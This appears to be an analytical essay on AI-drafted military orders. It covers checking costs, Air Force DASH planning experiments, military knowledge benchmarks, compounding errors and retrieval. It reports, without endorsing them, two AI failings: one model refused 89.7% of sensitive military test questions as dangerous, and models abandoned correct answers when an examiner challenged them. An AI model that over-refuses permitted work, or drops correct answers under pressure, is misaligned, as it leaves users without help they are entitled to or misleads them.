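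An officer who writes an order by hand looks up many of the facts while writing. When a model drafts the order, the staff looks them up afterwards. Suppose an order contains 300 facts and each takes a minute to check, so checking takes five hours. If the draft takes 50 minutes to produce and one officer would have needed six hours to write the order by hand, using the model saves ten minutes. Five section chiefs could do the checking in an hour, but they could also have divided up the writing.

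Redrafts can add much more checking. A model that rewrites the whole order after each change may introduce errors into lines that were correct, so four redrafts could require another 1,200 checks. An ordinary file-comparison program reduces the work by marking what has changed. If each redraft alters 20 facts, the staff has 80 more to check instead of 1,200. Version control may therefore save more time than a faster model would.

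The list of tasks taken from the division's order takes more work to check. The captains say their tool was faster and made fewer errors than people scanning the order by hand, but they again give no figures. A checker can look up each listed task and strike out any that the division never gave. But to find a task the tool left out, someone has to reread the division's order, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

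In the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, the division's chief logistics officer says that using AI for first drafts of orders cuts preparation by roughly five days, but she does not say how much checking follows. An operations officer in the division calls it "irresponsible" to assume that everything the systems generate is accurate enough. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, estimates that ChatGPT can take a product from nothing to 70% in seconds, but that the last five percentage points take real work from someone who knows the subject.

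A staff short of time may prefer to stop early. In *My Commander Is Available 24/7* (From the Green Notebook, 2025), an officer recounts making his staff accept a 70% course of action in three hours because a 90% one would have taken six to twelve. That can be sensible for a plan, since the battalions gain time to rehearse, but not for the facts in an order. Troops can carry out a rough plan if its phase lines are right, but inverted phase lines may get them killed, however refined the rest of the plan is.

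Drafting with a model probably saves time for a staff that can look facts up quickly and compare drafts automatically, but it may save none for a staff that can't. A trial could measure the saving by timing the same staff with and without a model, from receipt of the mission to the last correction.

### Where the captains and their commander agree

Bell and his captains both kept models out of course-of-action development, and the captains call this the most important finding of the exercise. They served in the same headquarters, so their agreement reflects one brigade's judgement rather than two independent ones.

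Better mapping tools might partly answer Bell's objection about three-dimensional space. The captains also mention terrain, but put more weight on tactical imagination and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. They leave the final decisions to the commander because an officer is responsible for them, and no improvement in the software would change that.

Despite the restriction, models still worked with times and distances because the brigade let them build timelines, which depend on movement times. Some time-distance figures were wrong by as much as an hour. A ban on one planning step does not cover calculations within a drafting task, but a rule that nobody may publish a movement time without recalculating it would cover both.

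Other parts of the Army set different limits on AI's role. The captains cite Colonel Jason Adler in support of their view, but his *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* (2025) also explores how AI could speed up the development of courses of action. The officer who settled for a 70% plan used an AI tool called D6.1 to stand in for his commander, and it wrote the planning guidance. In July 2026 the Army's research laboratory took COA-GPT, a tool that generates and compares options for planners, to a large experiment at Fort Irwin in California. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* says the tool could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Users can draw on a shared map to show the system what they want, which may partly answer Bell's objection, but the announcement gives no error rates.

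## The view that better-built systems remove most errors

The Air Force has published a few figures for tools that do similar work to COA-GPT, and in one experiment the best tool easily outperformed the people. Results like this support the view that factual errors come from immature software and that better design will remove most of them. People who hold this view also ask how often human staffs make errors in the same work, since a headquarters that rejects a tool still needs someone to do it.

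Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the Air Force's battle-management experiments, expected later versions of the AI tools to make fewer errors, but still wanted a person to check every plan. In summer 2025 the tools he saw recommended some plans that would not have worked. He blamed the schedule, which gave developers two weeks. "You've got to make sure that all the right factors are included," he said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

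He was describing one of the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At each event, software teams spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The battle managers first work through a simulated battle with their usual equipment to give the Air Force a baseline, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. Nearly all the published results come from Air Force press releases and interviews with the officers in charge, though a DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the second event.

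### The three experiments of 2025

In April 2025 four companies and a military team built tools that listed the possible and permitted actions towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that when American and Canadian battle managers tried the tools, average decision time fell sevenfold and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. "Machine answer errors were on par with human error," said Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the effort, but he gave neither error rate. The battle managers worked without the tools first, so practice may explain some of the gain, although the scenario changed between runs.

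In DASH-2, in July, six companies and a military team built tools that ranked the weapon systems available for a given target, including Army missile batteries and Navy destroyers as well as aircraft. General Claude said that a tool produced ten options in about 8 seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense calculated that this was 400 times as many options per second. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's next director, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). The two officers may have been timing different things, but neither explained how he got his figure.

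Some of the ten options were not viable. General Claude's example was an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a target under cloud that blocked its sensor. The tool had omitted a relevant condition rather than made up a weapon or a target, though The War Zone headlined its article *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the event, told DefenseScoop that some decisions were wrong because the Air Force had not supplied any weather variables. That would explain General Claude's example, though Finney did not link the two.

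Ohlund called the software's error rates "commensurate with human error". He added that one change to an algorithm would have raised a company's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. This is good evidence that programmers can fix the errors, because somebody had found a specific fault. But the higher figure is an estimate, and none of the accounts describes a run with the corrected program.

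In September, DASH-3 required complete courses of action. A plan for a bomber strike, for example, had to include the route, the refuelling and the suppression of air defences. Seven teams took part, again including one from the military, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard. Ohlund said his team "didn't observe hallucinations".

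DASH-3 did not show that the developers had solved the problem with cloud. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. This tested whether a plan could cope with a closed airfield, but not whether a program would reject an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Each event also set a different task, so the change from errors "on par" with people's to 97% against 48% does not measure progress.

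### The rounds held in 2026

The Air Force has published less about accuracy since then. In May 2026 it combined the three tasks in one experiment, MASH. One company's tool listed possible actions, another's matched weapons to them, and a third's added the supporting forces. A wrong answer from the first tool could therefore carry through to the other two, just as an early error can carry through an agent's later steps.

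A captain who took part said that one task had taken his team up to an hour and that with the tool they could do five or six. He called the options accurate, but *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission* (Henley, 2026) gives no error rate. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that "data analysis is ongoing" (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*).

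The U.S. Air Force's *Decision Advantage Sprint for Human Machine Teaming (DASH) Event* (2026), a call for proposals, scheduled another round for 13 to 23 July. At the latest DASH, software from the Air Force's research laboratory measured each run and immediately showed developers and operators the results, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*. Henley gives no accuracy figures.

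### What kind of software the teams built

It matters whether these tools were language models, because a program that picks from a fixed list of aircraft and weapons cannot invent one. Finding no hallucinations in such a program's output is not evidence of how often a language model would hallucinate.

The Air Force specified the inputs and the expected outputs. Everything in between was "totally up to industry", Ohlund told SIGNAL Media in *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*. The Air Force has kept the companies' names secret, so outsiders cannot easily look up what each one built.

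The U.S. Air Force's *REQUEST FOR INFORMATION (RFI) Transformational Model* (2023) shows that the Transformational Model, on which the experiments rest, is closer to a set of engineering diagrams than to an AI. The model breaks command and control into separate decisions and defines what each one requires. The software teams then build programs to help with those decisions. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* has added some confusion by calling the first round's tools "agentic AI" and describing the model as an AI too.

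One company, Raft, said in an announcement in Defense and Munitions that its entry used a "decision engine" called StarSage alongside a platform that combined data, AI agents and language models, which makes the entry a hybrid. Raft claims that StarSage succeeded 99% of the time at identifying and responding to hostile formations, but it is reporting on its own product and does not define success.

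Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two of the DASH-2 companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, which looks more like the work of an optimiser, a program that scores a large number of combinations, than of a chatbot writing out plans. However, Ohlund warned after DASH-3 that language models might not know military jargon, which suggests that at least one team used one. The tools were probably a mixture, and no public account gives the number that used a language model or explains what they used it for.

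### Closed lists, typed fields and constraint checks

Developers can design systems that make some errors impossible and automatically reject others before a person sees them. This case for better design doesn't depend on how the DASH tools worked.

A closed list contains every permitted answer. For DASH-2, the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) asked for a ranking of units and weapon systems that could achieve a given effect, so a tool could choose from those in the scenario. Software can also restrict a language model to a closed list. The fictional battalion in the annotated order had only companies A to C. Once the model has written "Company", the software can block every continuation except those three letters, so "Company D" cannot appear.

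But a model restricted to a closed list must still choose from it. If the commander has not yet named a reserve and the model may write only A, B or C, it will give the job to a real company that should not have it. This error is harder to spot than an invented company, so the list needs an entry for "not yet decided".

Typed fields restrict the form of an answer. A start time must be a clock time, and a distance must be a number of kilometres. They stop a model from writing "shortly after dawn" where the movement table needs 0530, but they don't ensure that 0530 is correct.

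Constraint checks compare facts with one another. In the DASH-2 example, the weapon's record would list an infrared sensor and the target's record would list the cloud cover. A rule would reject the weapon if cloud lay between it and the target. If nobody has entered the cloud cover, a program that treats the blank as clear sky can recommend the wrong weapon, while one that treats it as unknown requests the weather or warns the battle manager. The Air Force also asked for tools that expose "uncertainties, gaps, and conflicts", which would include a missing weather entry.

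Some constraints can't be checked by a rule alone. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has set researchers a goal, not yet met, of building simplified physics models that can evaluate a course of action 100,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a program could simulate an hour of fighting in 0.036 seconds and reject a plan in which, for example, the fuel runs out.

These methods deal with the six kinds of error unequally:

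| Kind of error | What the system can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Accept only units and control measures on a closed list | The model puts an invented name in a passage of free text |
| Substitution | Check the unit's equipment and parent headquarters | Two real units both fit |
| Inversion of order | Require the breach to finish before the crossing starts | Nobody wrote a rule for that sequence |
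| Outdated fact | Reject entries older than a set limit | The fact changed yesterday |
| Wrong calculation | Do the sum in ordinary software | Someone entered the wrong speed |
| Omission of a relevant condition | Refuse to continue until someone enters the bridge's weight limit | Nobody thought to include the condition |

At Fort Polk, a list taken from the brigade's overlay would have blocked the invented control measures, and a rule about the order of the phase lines would have caught the inversion. The staff would have had to enter each new line before the model could mention it, which takes time but keeps the overlay current. Parts of an order, including the commander's intent and much of the description of the enemy, would remain free text, where a closed list cannot cover every claim.

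Keeping each tool's job narrow also makes its errors easier to notice. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-management software programmes, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that when a tool's use is restricted, people still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like.

### What the 97% measures

A viable plan can contain false statements. Suppose a plan gives a jammer's range as 90 km when the data sheet says 60 km. If the aircraft carrying it flies within 40 km of the target, the jammer will still work and an evaluator may well pass the plan. A plan can also get every fact right but leave too little time for refuelling. The published accounts omit who judged viability and by what rules, so the 97% cannot be read as a rate of factual accuracy.

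The headline figure is also the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published the average or the worst. Luck can account for part of a best score. If seven equally good tools each had a true rate of 90% and evaluators judged 30 options from each, there would be roughly a three-in-four chance that at least one tool got 29 or more right (about 97%). The real number of options is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much luck contributed. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions". This suggests that the usual output needed more work than the headline figure implies, though it isn't an error rate either.

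Ohlund's statement about hallucinations has similar problems. Henley defines them as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs". Even the best tool produced options that failed the viability test, so the team must have meant something narrower, perhaps invented facts. The strength of its finding depends on how many outputs it checked. If an evaluator properly checks 300 statements and finds no inventions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. With 30 statements, it could be as high as about 10%.

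The winning tool had considerable human help. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, that both sides received about 20 pages of material, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of weapon data. The company behind the best tool put all the data into a consistent form and translated the written passages for its software. A staff in combat would have to repeat that work whenever the situation changed, or find a tool that could do it reliably. Ohlund considered none of the companies' tools ready for operational use. Producing courses of action was also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

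### How good the people were

The 48% does not reflect normal performance, because Ohlund's team deliberately gave the battle managers unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under pressure for an hour. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The battle managers also had to use unclassified approximations of the networks and weapon data they knew. People often forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas the best tools retained all of it.

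The human result still matters, because a staff in a major war will also be tired and will face problems it has not practised. At DASH-2 a staff sergeant told DefenseScoop that he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed a sensor, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. With a closed list that includes the satellite, he would at least see it as an option. It would be unreasonable to reject a tool for errors that the staff would have made anyway.

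But DASH-2's tools produced thirty times as many options as people did, so at the same error rate they produced thirty times as many bad ones. If 70% of the 300 solutions to a problem are valid, 90 are invalid. Ranking the solutions helps, because a battle manager may read only the top five. In that case, the error rate that matters is the rate among those five, which the Air Force has not published.

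People and machines may also make different mistakes, which would help them catch each other's. Suppose a planner and a tool each overlook cloud in 10% of cases. If they fail independently, both miss it only 1% of the time, but if they fail in the same cases, both still miss it 10% of the time. Finney said people consider weather automatically, so a person reviewing DASH-2's recommendations had a fair chance of noticing the problem with the infrared weapon. Breaking Defense pointed out that an error this subtle takes expertise to correct, and the airman with two years' training might not have seen it.

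### The claim for GenAI.mil

The Pentagon made a much broader claim when it launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. The site opened with Gemini for Government, a version of Google's model, and was intended for 3 million civilian and military personnel (Google Cloud, 2025). The War Department (2025), as the Defense Department now calls itself, said that Gemini is "web-grounded against Google Search", meaning that it can look up web pages and use them in its answers, and that this "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations".

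The announcement offers no evidence for that claim, such as a test or an error rate with or without the search. Vincent (2025), covering the launch for DefenseScoop, quoted the claim and noted that details about implementation were "sparse". The department later added ChatGPT and Grok to the site (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The launch announcement's claim was about Gemini and does not cover those models.

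Web search may well help with public facts, such as the title of a current manual. It won't find the phase lines in tonight's order, because they shouldn't be on the web. Search also only gives the model more text to read, and the model can still misread a page or write something that no page supports. With a closed list, the software accepts only the names on the brigade's overlay, so it will reject Phase Line BIRCH, which isn't on the overlay, whatever the model has read.

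## How often models get forces, equipment and doctrine wrong

A staff can't judge how much a web search or a closed list helps without knowing how often a model is wrong without one. Most published figures come from exam-style tests in which models answered from memory. On multiple-choice questions about US doctrine and military law, the best models got about 5 to 8% wrong and the weakest small ones got as much as 39% wrong. Models probably do worse when they have to write the answer themselves. None of these tests measured the number of false statements in an actual order.

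### Four sets of exam questions

The oldest set of tests is the Army's own MilBench, which Ruiz and Sell (2024) describe in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*. They built it to assess TRACLM, a family of small models that they trained on more than 4,300 Army publications. One of its tests uses questions from West Point and the Army's Command and General Staff College. The staff college questions came from online study guides and were out of date, so a model could lose a mark for giving the current rule.

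*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge of the law of war, the rules of engagement (which govern when soldiers may use force) and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) drew its questions from US doctrine and ten years of defence news. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, paid for most of that work. EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for military use, described four private test sets in *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), a paper about its own product.

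| Test | Questions | Scoring | Result from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz and Sell | 577 from Army exams | Multiple choice | 60.8% to 72.9% right for five open models |
| Johns and colleagues | 519 on military law and ethics | Multiple choice; a refusal counts as a failure | 81.1% (Mistral 7B) to 95.4% (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0) |
| Park and colleagues, first part | 973 on doctrine and news | Multiple choice | 63.0% to 77.8% for small general models, 92.2% for GPT-5 |
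| Park and colleagues, second part | 2,638 on doctrine and news | Another model marks written answers from 1 to 5, rescaled to 100 | 47.3 to 58.6 for correctness for small general models, 72.9 for GPT-5 |
| FitzGerald and colleagues, largest set | 5,000 on general military subjects | Another model marks written answers | EdgeRunner's model made 5.4% fewer errors than GPT-5; absolute scores withheld |

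The strongest model in the table, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so current models may do better. The questions come almost entirely from US publications in English, and the published scores do not report order of battle or weapon ranges separately. They therefore don't show how reliably a model recalls, for example, the structure of a Russian brigade.

Training on doctrine helps, but less than the headline scores suggest. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3, an 8-billion-parameter Chinese model, on military publications and questions about them. This halved its wrong answers on the multiple-choice test, from 28% to 14%, but raised its correctness score for written answers only from 55.4 to 60.9. The Army's TRACLM scored 69.9% on the exam questions, nine points more than a general model built on a similar base. But Meta's Llama 3, a model of about the same size with no special Army training,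 scored 72.9%.

### Why multiple choice flatters a model

A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. If it answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. GPT-5's score of 92.2% would then mean that it answered 89.6% of the questions without guessing and guessed on the other 10.4%, although it got only 7.8% wrong. Tulu 3, the weakest small model in the same test, scored 63.0%, which would mean that it answered about half without guessing.

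Some options are also easy to rule out without knowing any doctrine. A sample question from Johns and colleagues is about the limits on an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. One wrong option forbids any attack that harms a civilian, and the other permits the attack "without restriction". A reader who had never read the manual might well choose the middle option, which is correct. This may be why GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 89.6% on the test and the much newer GPT-5 Mini scored only 94.3%.

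The question format can change which model ranks higher. Tulu 3 came last among the small general models on Park and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but first for correctness when it had to write its answers. Drafting an order is closer to the second task, because the model has to write details such as phase lines itself rather than pick them from a list.

GPT-5's score may be biased because Park and colleagues also used GPT-5 to select the questions. It kept 973 multiple-choice questions that it rated valid and difficult, from a pool of 8,163. Choosing difficult questions should lower its score. But GPT-5 also judged whether the official answers were right, so it could reject questions where it disagreed with them, which should raise its score. The paper doesn't show which effect was larger. Five practitioners from a defence company later audited 400 of the questions and passed them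 all, but a question could pass despite failing one of the checks, which included factual correctness.

The scores for written answers aren't percentages of true statements either. An answer with one small error might get 4 out of 5, and so might a true but vague one. GPT-5's 72.9 therefore doesn't mean that 27.1% of its answers were false.

### The scores that EdgeRunner withheld

EdgeRunner published its results only relative to GPT-5's. With both models on their medium reasoning setting, its model made 5.4% fewer errors on the 5,000 general questions and 32% more on combat medicine, although the second difference could be due to chance. Relative figures are not much use to a commander, because "5.4% fewer errors" could mean an error rate of 1.9% instead of 2%, or 38% instead of 40%.

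The margins of error in the same paper suggest that the second pair is closer. If a judge marks n answers as simply right or wrong, and a share e of them is wrong, the standard error of that share is √(e(1 − e)/n). FitzGerald and colleagues give GPT-5's standard error on the large set as 1.73% of its error rate. Putting n = 5,000 into the formula and solving for e gives

e = 1/(1 + 5,000 × 0.0173²) ≈ 0.40

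GPT-5 apparently got about 40% of the general questions wrong. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 5.5% for the 446 questions on combat medicine. The company has not confirmed these inferences. Other rows of its results give 37% to 41% for the general questions, so the assumption of simple right-or-wrong marking seems close but not exact.

The judge may have failed some answers for being incomplete, so a 40% failure rate would not mean that 40% of the answers contained an invention. A model wrote the questions from passages in individual publications, and although three Army officers then vetted them, some probably asked for details that no officer would know from memory either. The contrast with medicine is still informative, because a single error rate for "military facts" would hide it. The same model seems to have been wrong about seven times as often on one military subject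 as on medicine, perhaps because far more civilian writing covers how to stop bleeding than the contents of a logistics regulation.

### When the model should have said it did not know

A second EdgeRunner paper, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence on how models handle questions with no answer. One of its test sets has 1,047 model-written questions about sensitive military subjects. Many contain made-up terms, and others leave out essential information. One asks for the weaknesses of "the carrier's electromagnetic warfare suite" without naming the carrier.

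The right reply to such a question is that the model lacks the information, but models seldom gave it. Across 31 general models, the highest rate of replies citing a lack of information was 12.4%, from a version of Grok 4.1. DeepSeek R1 cited it for 1.6% of the questions and answered 67.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered only 2.1%, but it refused 89.7% on the grounds that the subject was dangerous and cited a lack of information for only 1.1%. Refusing questions on dangerous subjects won't stop a model from inventing a bridge's weight limit, because a question about a bridge doesn't sound dangerous.

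DeepSeek's 67.1% is not the rate at which it invented facts, because the paper does not count the questions that had no answer. The scoring program also started by searching for phrases such as "I can't", so a reply that only asked which carrier the user meant would probably have counted as an answer.

A fair comparison of models has to separate wrong answers from refusals, as SimpleQA does. This is the set of short factual questions on which GPT-5-mini did well by declining to answer. If a model answers 50 questions out of 100 and gets 10 wrong, its error rate is 10% of all the questions but 20% of those it attempted. The second figure is the better guide to a draft order, because the draft contains only the facts the model included.

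Neither figure from a civilian test can substitute for a military one. In Park and colleagues' results, IBM's small Granite model beat Qwen3-8B by 13 points on TruthfulQA, a test built on popular misconceptions, but lost to it by almost 6 points on the military questions. Military staff work differs from civilian tests in both subject and task. A model can decline a standalone trivia question, but an order has blanks, such as the start time and the reserve, that the staff needs someone to fill in.

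### Errors that examiners wrote down

Ruiz and Sell asked Zephyr, a small general model, for the Army's eight principles of sustainment. It invented a list that began "Planning, Organization, Training, Equipment". When they then asked about supplying an armoured brigade, it described Class III supplies as consumables and Class V as repair parts, but Class III is fuel and Class V is ammunition. A logistics officer who used that answer could send repair parts to a brigade that needed ammunition.

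TRACLM correctly named seven of the eight principles but listed "awareness" where the Army's sustainment manual, ADP 4-0, has "integration". The paper nevertheless presents this answer, beside Zephyr's, as an example of "perfect recall". The error presumably went unnoticed because "awareness" sounds as military as the correct principles.

Newer and much larger models make mistakes of this kind too. For *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave four of them the college's oral examination in February and March 2026. Their test is also called MilBench but is unrelated to the Army's earlier one. All four models passed, but ChatGPT 5.2 presented the outdated Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System as a current acquisition process and cited the college's curriculum, which it had never seen. Gemini 3.1 said the joint forces' concept for fighting was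 multidomain operations, when the right answer was the Joint Warfighting Concept.

The college graded the integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication, with no separate mark for accuracy. A model could therefore get facts wrong and still receive a B+, which was ChatGPT's average grade. The examiners also didn't count true and false statements, so the examination gives no error rate. They noticed that all the models tended to change their answers when challenged, so an officer who asks a model whether it is sure may cause it to abandon a correct answer.

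Boyce and colleagues also mention a war game at the college in which an AI system never drew the planners' attention to Taiwan, a critical factor, because the scenario material it was given did not cover it. A question-based test would not have found this omission, since asking about Taiwan would have raised the subject.

These cases concern doctrine and planning, and none involves an invented battalion or a false weapon range. That may reflect what examiners ask and what anyone can publish more than what models get right. To show that an order put a battalion in the wrong place, someone would have to reveal the right one. A staff that corrects a draft also has little reason to keep the faulty version. The captains at Fort Polk reported wrong designations and invented control measures but quoted none of them. Companies also withhold results. EdgeRunner keeps its questions secret, citing national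 security, although it invites members of the US military to ask for an audit.

### From one fact to a whole order

Even a low error rate per fact can make it likely that a long document contains at least one error. Suppose an order contains 200 facts, and each has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others. The expected number of errors is 200p, and the chance that the order contains none is (1 − p)²⁰⁰.

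| Chance that a single fact is wrong | Expected errors in 200 facts | Chance of an order with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 3% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2 | 13% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% |

To have a 90% chance of producing an order with no factual errors, the model could get only about one fact in 1,900 wrong. None of the exam scores is close to that accuracy. The scores also don't apply directly to an order, because most of its facts should come from documents in the prompt rather than from the model's memory.

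Facts in an order are rarely independent. If the model uses the wrong march speed, every arrival time in the movement table is wrong. If it relies on a replaced manual, several references may be wrong. Suppose the same 200 facts fall into 20 groups of ten, the facts in each group are either all right or all wrong, and each group has a 3% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is still six, but the chance of an order with no errors rises from 0.2% to 0.97²⁰, or 54%, and orders with errors have 13 on average. Grouped errors are also consistent with one another, so a reader who compares the arrival times will find that they agree.

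The chance of error also varies from fact to fact. If a model copies 190 facts from the prompt and gets 0.1% of them wrong, and supplies the other ten from memory and gets 30% of those wrong, the order has about a 2% chance of containing no errors. If an officer checks and corrects just those ten, the chance rises to 83%. A system that correctly marked which facts came from memory would therefore save a lot of checking.

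### What a proper measurement would need

Several military experiments have scored the work of language models without counting false facts. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested the Army laboratory's planning tool in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. A plan gained 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or driven back across. Giving the wrong range for a tank in the written summary would not change the score. *WARBENCH* (2026) compared nine models on military decisions rather than recall. Schroder and colleagues reported that their planning tool had trouble interpreting data, even after training on operational manuals, but did not report in their summary how often this happened.

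Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, come a little closer to measuring how often models make errors. They work for China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned company, and had models write reports on simulated battles. Three people and three other models scored the reports out of ten, with accuracy counting for 30% of the score and attractive layout for 20%. A report could get 4 for accuracy and still score 8.2 overall if it got 10 for everything else. The people gave the best model's reports about the same overall score. The paper also describes MilChat, a Chinese model trained to answer questions about enemy equipment, but gives no error rate for it.

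The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, complains in *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* that there are few proper benchmarking studies. A useful study would have models write complete staff products instead of answering exam questions. Checkers would split each product into single claims ("Company B is the reserve", "the column starts at 0300") and compare every claim with its authoritative source. They would have to use the uncorrected first draft and record whether the model took each fact from the prompt, its memory or a calculation. They would count blanks and refusals separately.

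They would then sort the errors by kind and consequence. A tool that swaps two phase lines in every third order is far more dangerous than one that misspells six village names in every order, even though it makes fewer errors. To count omissions, the checkers would have to list in advance the conditions the order should mention, such as the weight limit of each bridge on the route.

*MA-Bench* (2026) already provides much of the material for such a study. Its test packets imitate what a planning staff receives in a crisis. Each contains ten to twelve documents, including orders of battle, an intelligence summary and the commander's guidance, for an invented crisis in a real place. None of the text is on the public internet, so a model cannot have memorised it. Experts wrote a rubric for each scenario, and a model grades the staff product against the rubric and joint planning doctrine. Such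 a rubric is well suited to finding omissions, but finding invented facts requires checking each sentence of the product against the packet.

The sample would have to be large. If the true error rate is 0.5%, checking 3,000 independent facts, or 15 orders of 200 facts each, would measure it to within about a quarter of a percentage point. If errors come in groups of ten, as in the earlier example, the same precision takes 150 orders. The checkers should also check orders that officers wrote by hand, without knowing which orders a model wrote. The War College's examiners all knew they were grading a machine, and Boyce and colleagues recommend blind grading next time.

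Secrecy need not prevent any of this. Researchers could publish every false sentence from an order about an invented crisis. An army could make the same count on its classified orders and publish only the number of errors of each kind.

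## Whether retrieval from authoritative sources lowers the error rate

Most of the exam scores came from models answering from memory, and a careful staff would not use a model that way. Retrieval from manuals, databases or the unit's own files usually makes answers more accurate. In the best-documented comparison, though, legal research tools that searched authoritative databases in 2024 still gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, compared with 43% for a general model with no database.

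### How a system looks up a howitzer's range

Suppose an intelligence officer wants to know how far the enemy's G-21 howitzers, a fictional model, can fire a standard shell. The G-21 reaches 17 km with a standard shell and 24 km with a rocket-assisted one, and a long equipment handbook lists both figures in the same row of a table.

Before the officer asks anything, a program splits the handbook into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because a model can't process a whole library for every question. Park and colleagues, whose doctrine test appears in the previous section, prepared 8,119 US military publications this way, about 126 million tokens. Their software kept the headings and cut the text at section boundaries instead of at a fixed length. It also removed tables of contents, reference lists and near-duplicates.

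The program then indexes the passages, usually in two ways. A keyword index records which words each passage contains and gives rare words more weight. A simple weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of passages and n is the number containing the word. If "G-21" occurs in 10 of 100,000 passages and "range" in 20,000, the weights are 9.2 and 1.6, so the gun's name affects the search results much more. The other index uses a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It can match "how far can it fire" to a passage that says "maximum range", but it may barely distinguish a G-21 from a G-21M.

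When the officer asks the question, the system searches both indexes and ranks the results. Park and colleagues combined the two methods and re-ranked the results, but they did this to write training examples for their own model, so their work doesn't show how much retrieval would help a staff.

The system pastes the best few passages into the prompt, each with its title and page number, and adds the officer's question. The model should reply that the G-21 fires a standard shell 17 km and cite the handbook page. In a basic system, the model writes the citation like the rest of the answer, by producing likely text, so a page number does not prove that it used that page.

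### Where the lookup fails

Each step can produce a wrong answer. The table also shows what would change if the system queried an equipment database instead of searching text.

| What goes wrong | Answer the officer might get | Would a database query prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds the wrong passage | 500 km, which is how far the vehicle can drive on a full tank | Yes, if firing range and driving range are separate fields |
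| The search finds a similar designation | 20 km, the range of the G-21M | Yes, if the query requires an exact match |
| Splitting cuts a table's headings off its rows | 24 km, because the model can't tell which column is which | Yes, because every number stays in its field |
| The model ignores the passage | 15 km, from memory | Only if software copies the value into the product |
| The model merges two sources | "All G-21 batteries can fire 24 km", from the handbook and a report that one battery has rocket-assisted shells | Only if the database records each battery's ammunition |
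| The model cites a real page that does not support the claim | 24 km with a standard shell, citing the page that gives 17 km | Only if software attaches the record to the value |

The officer would probably reject 500 km at once. The most dangerous answer is 15 km, because a commander who believed it might put a headquarters 16 km from the guns, within their actual range.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, suggest that a model may follow a general rule and ignore an exception that the search has placed in its prompt, because it saw far more text about the rule in training. They also point out that a retrieved passage may resemble the question but not apply to it, because the law differs between places and periods. Military rules vary in a similar way. A paragraph on how a division plans its fires may share nearly every word with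 a brigade officer's question and still not apply to a brigade.

### Text search and database queries

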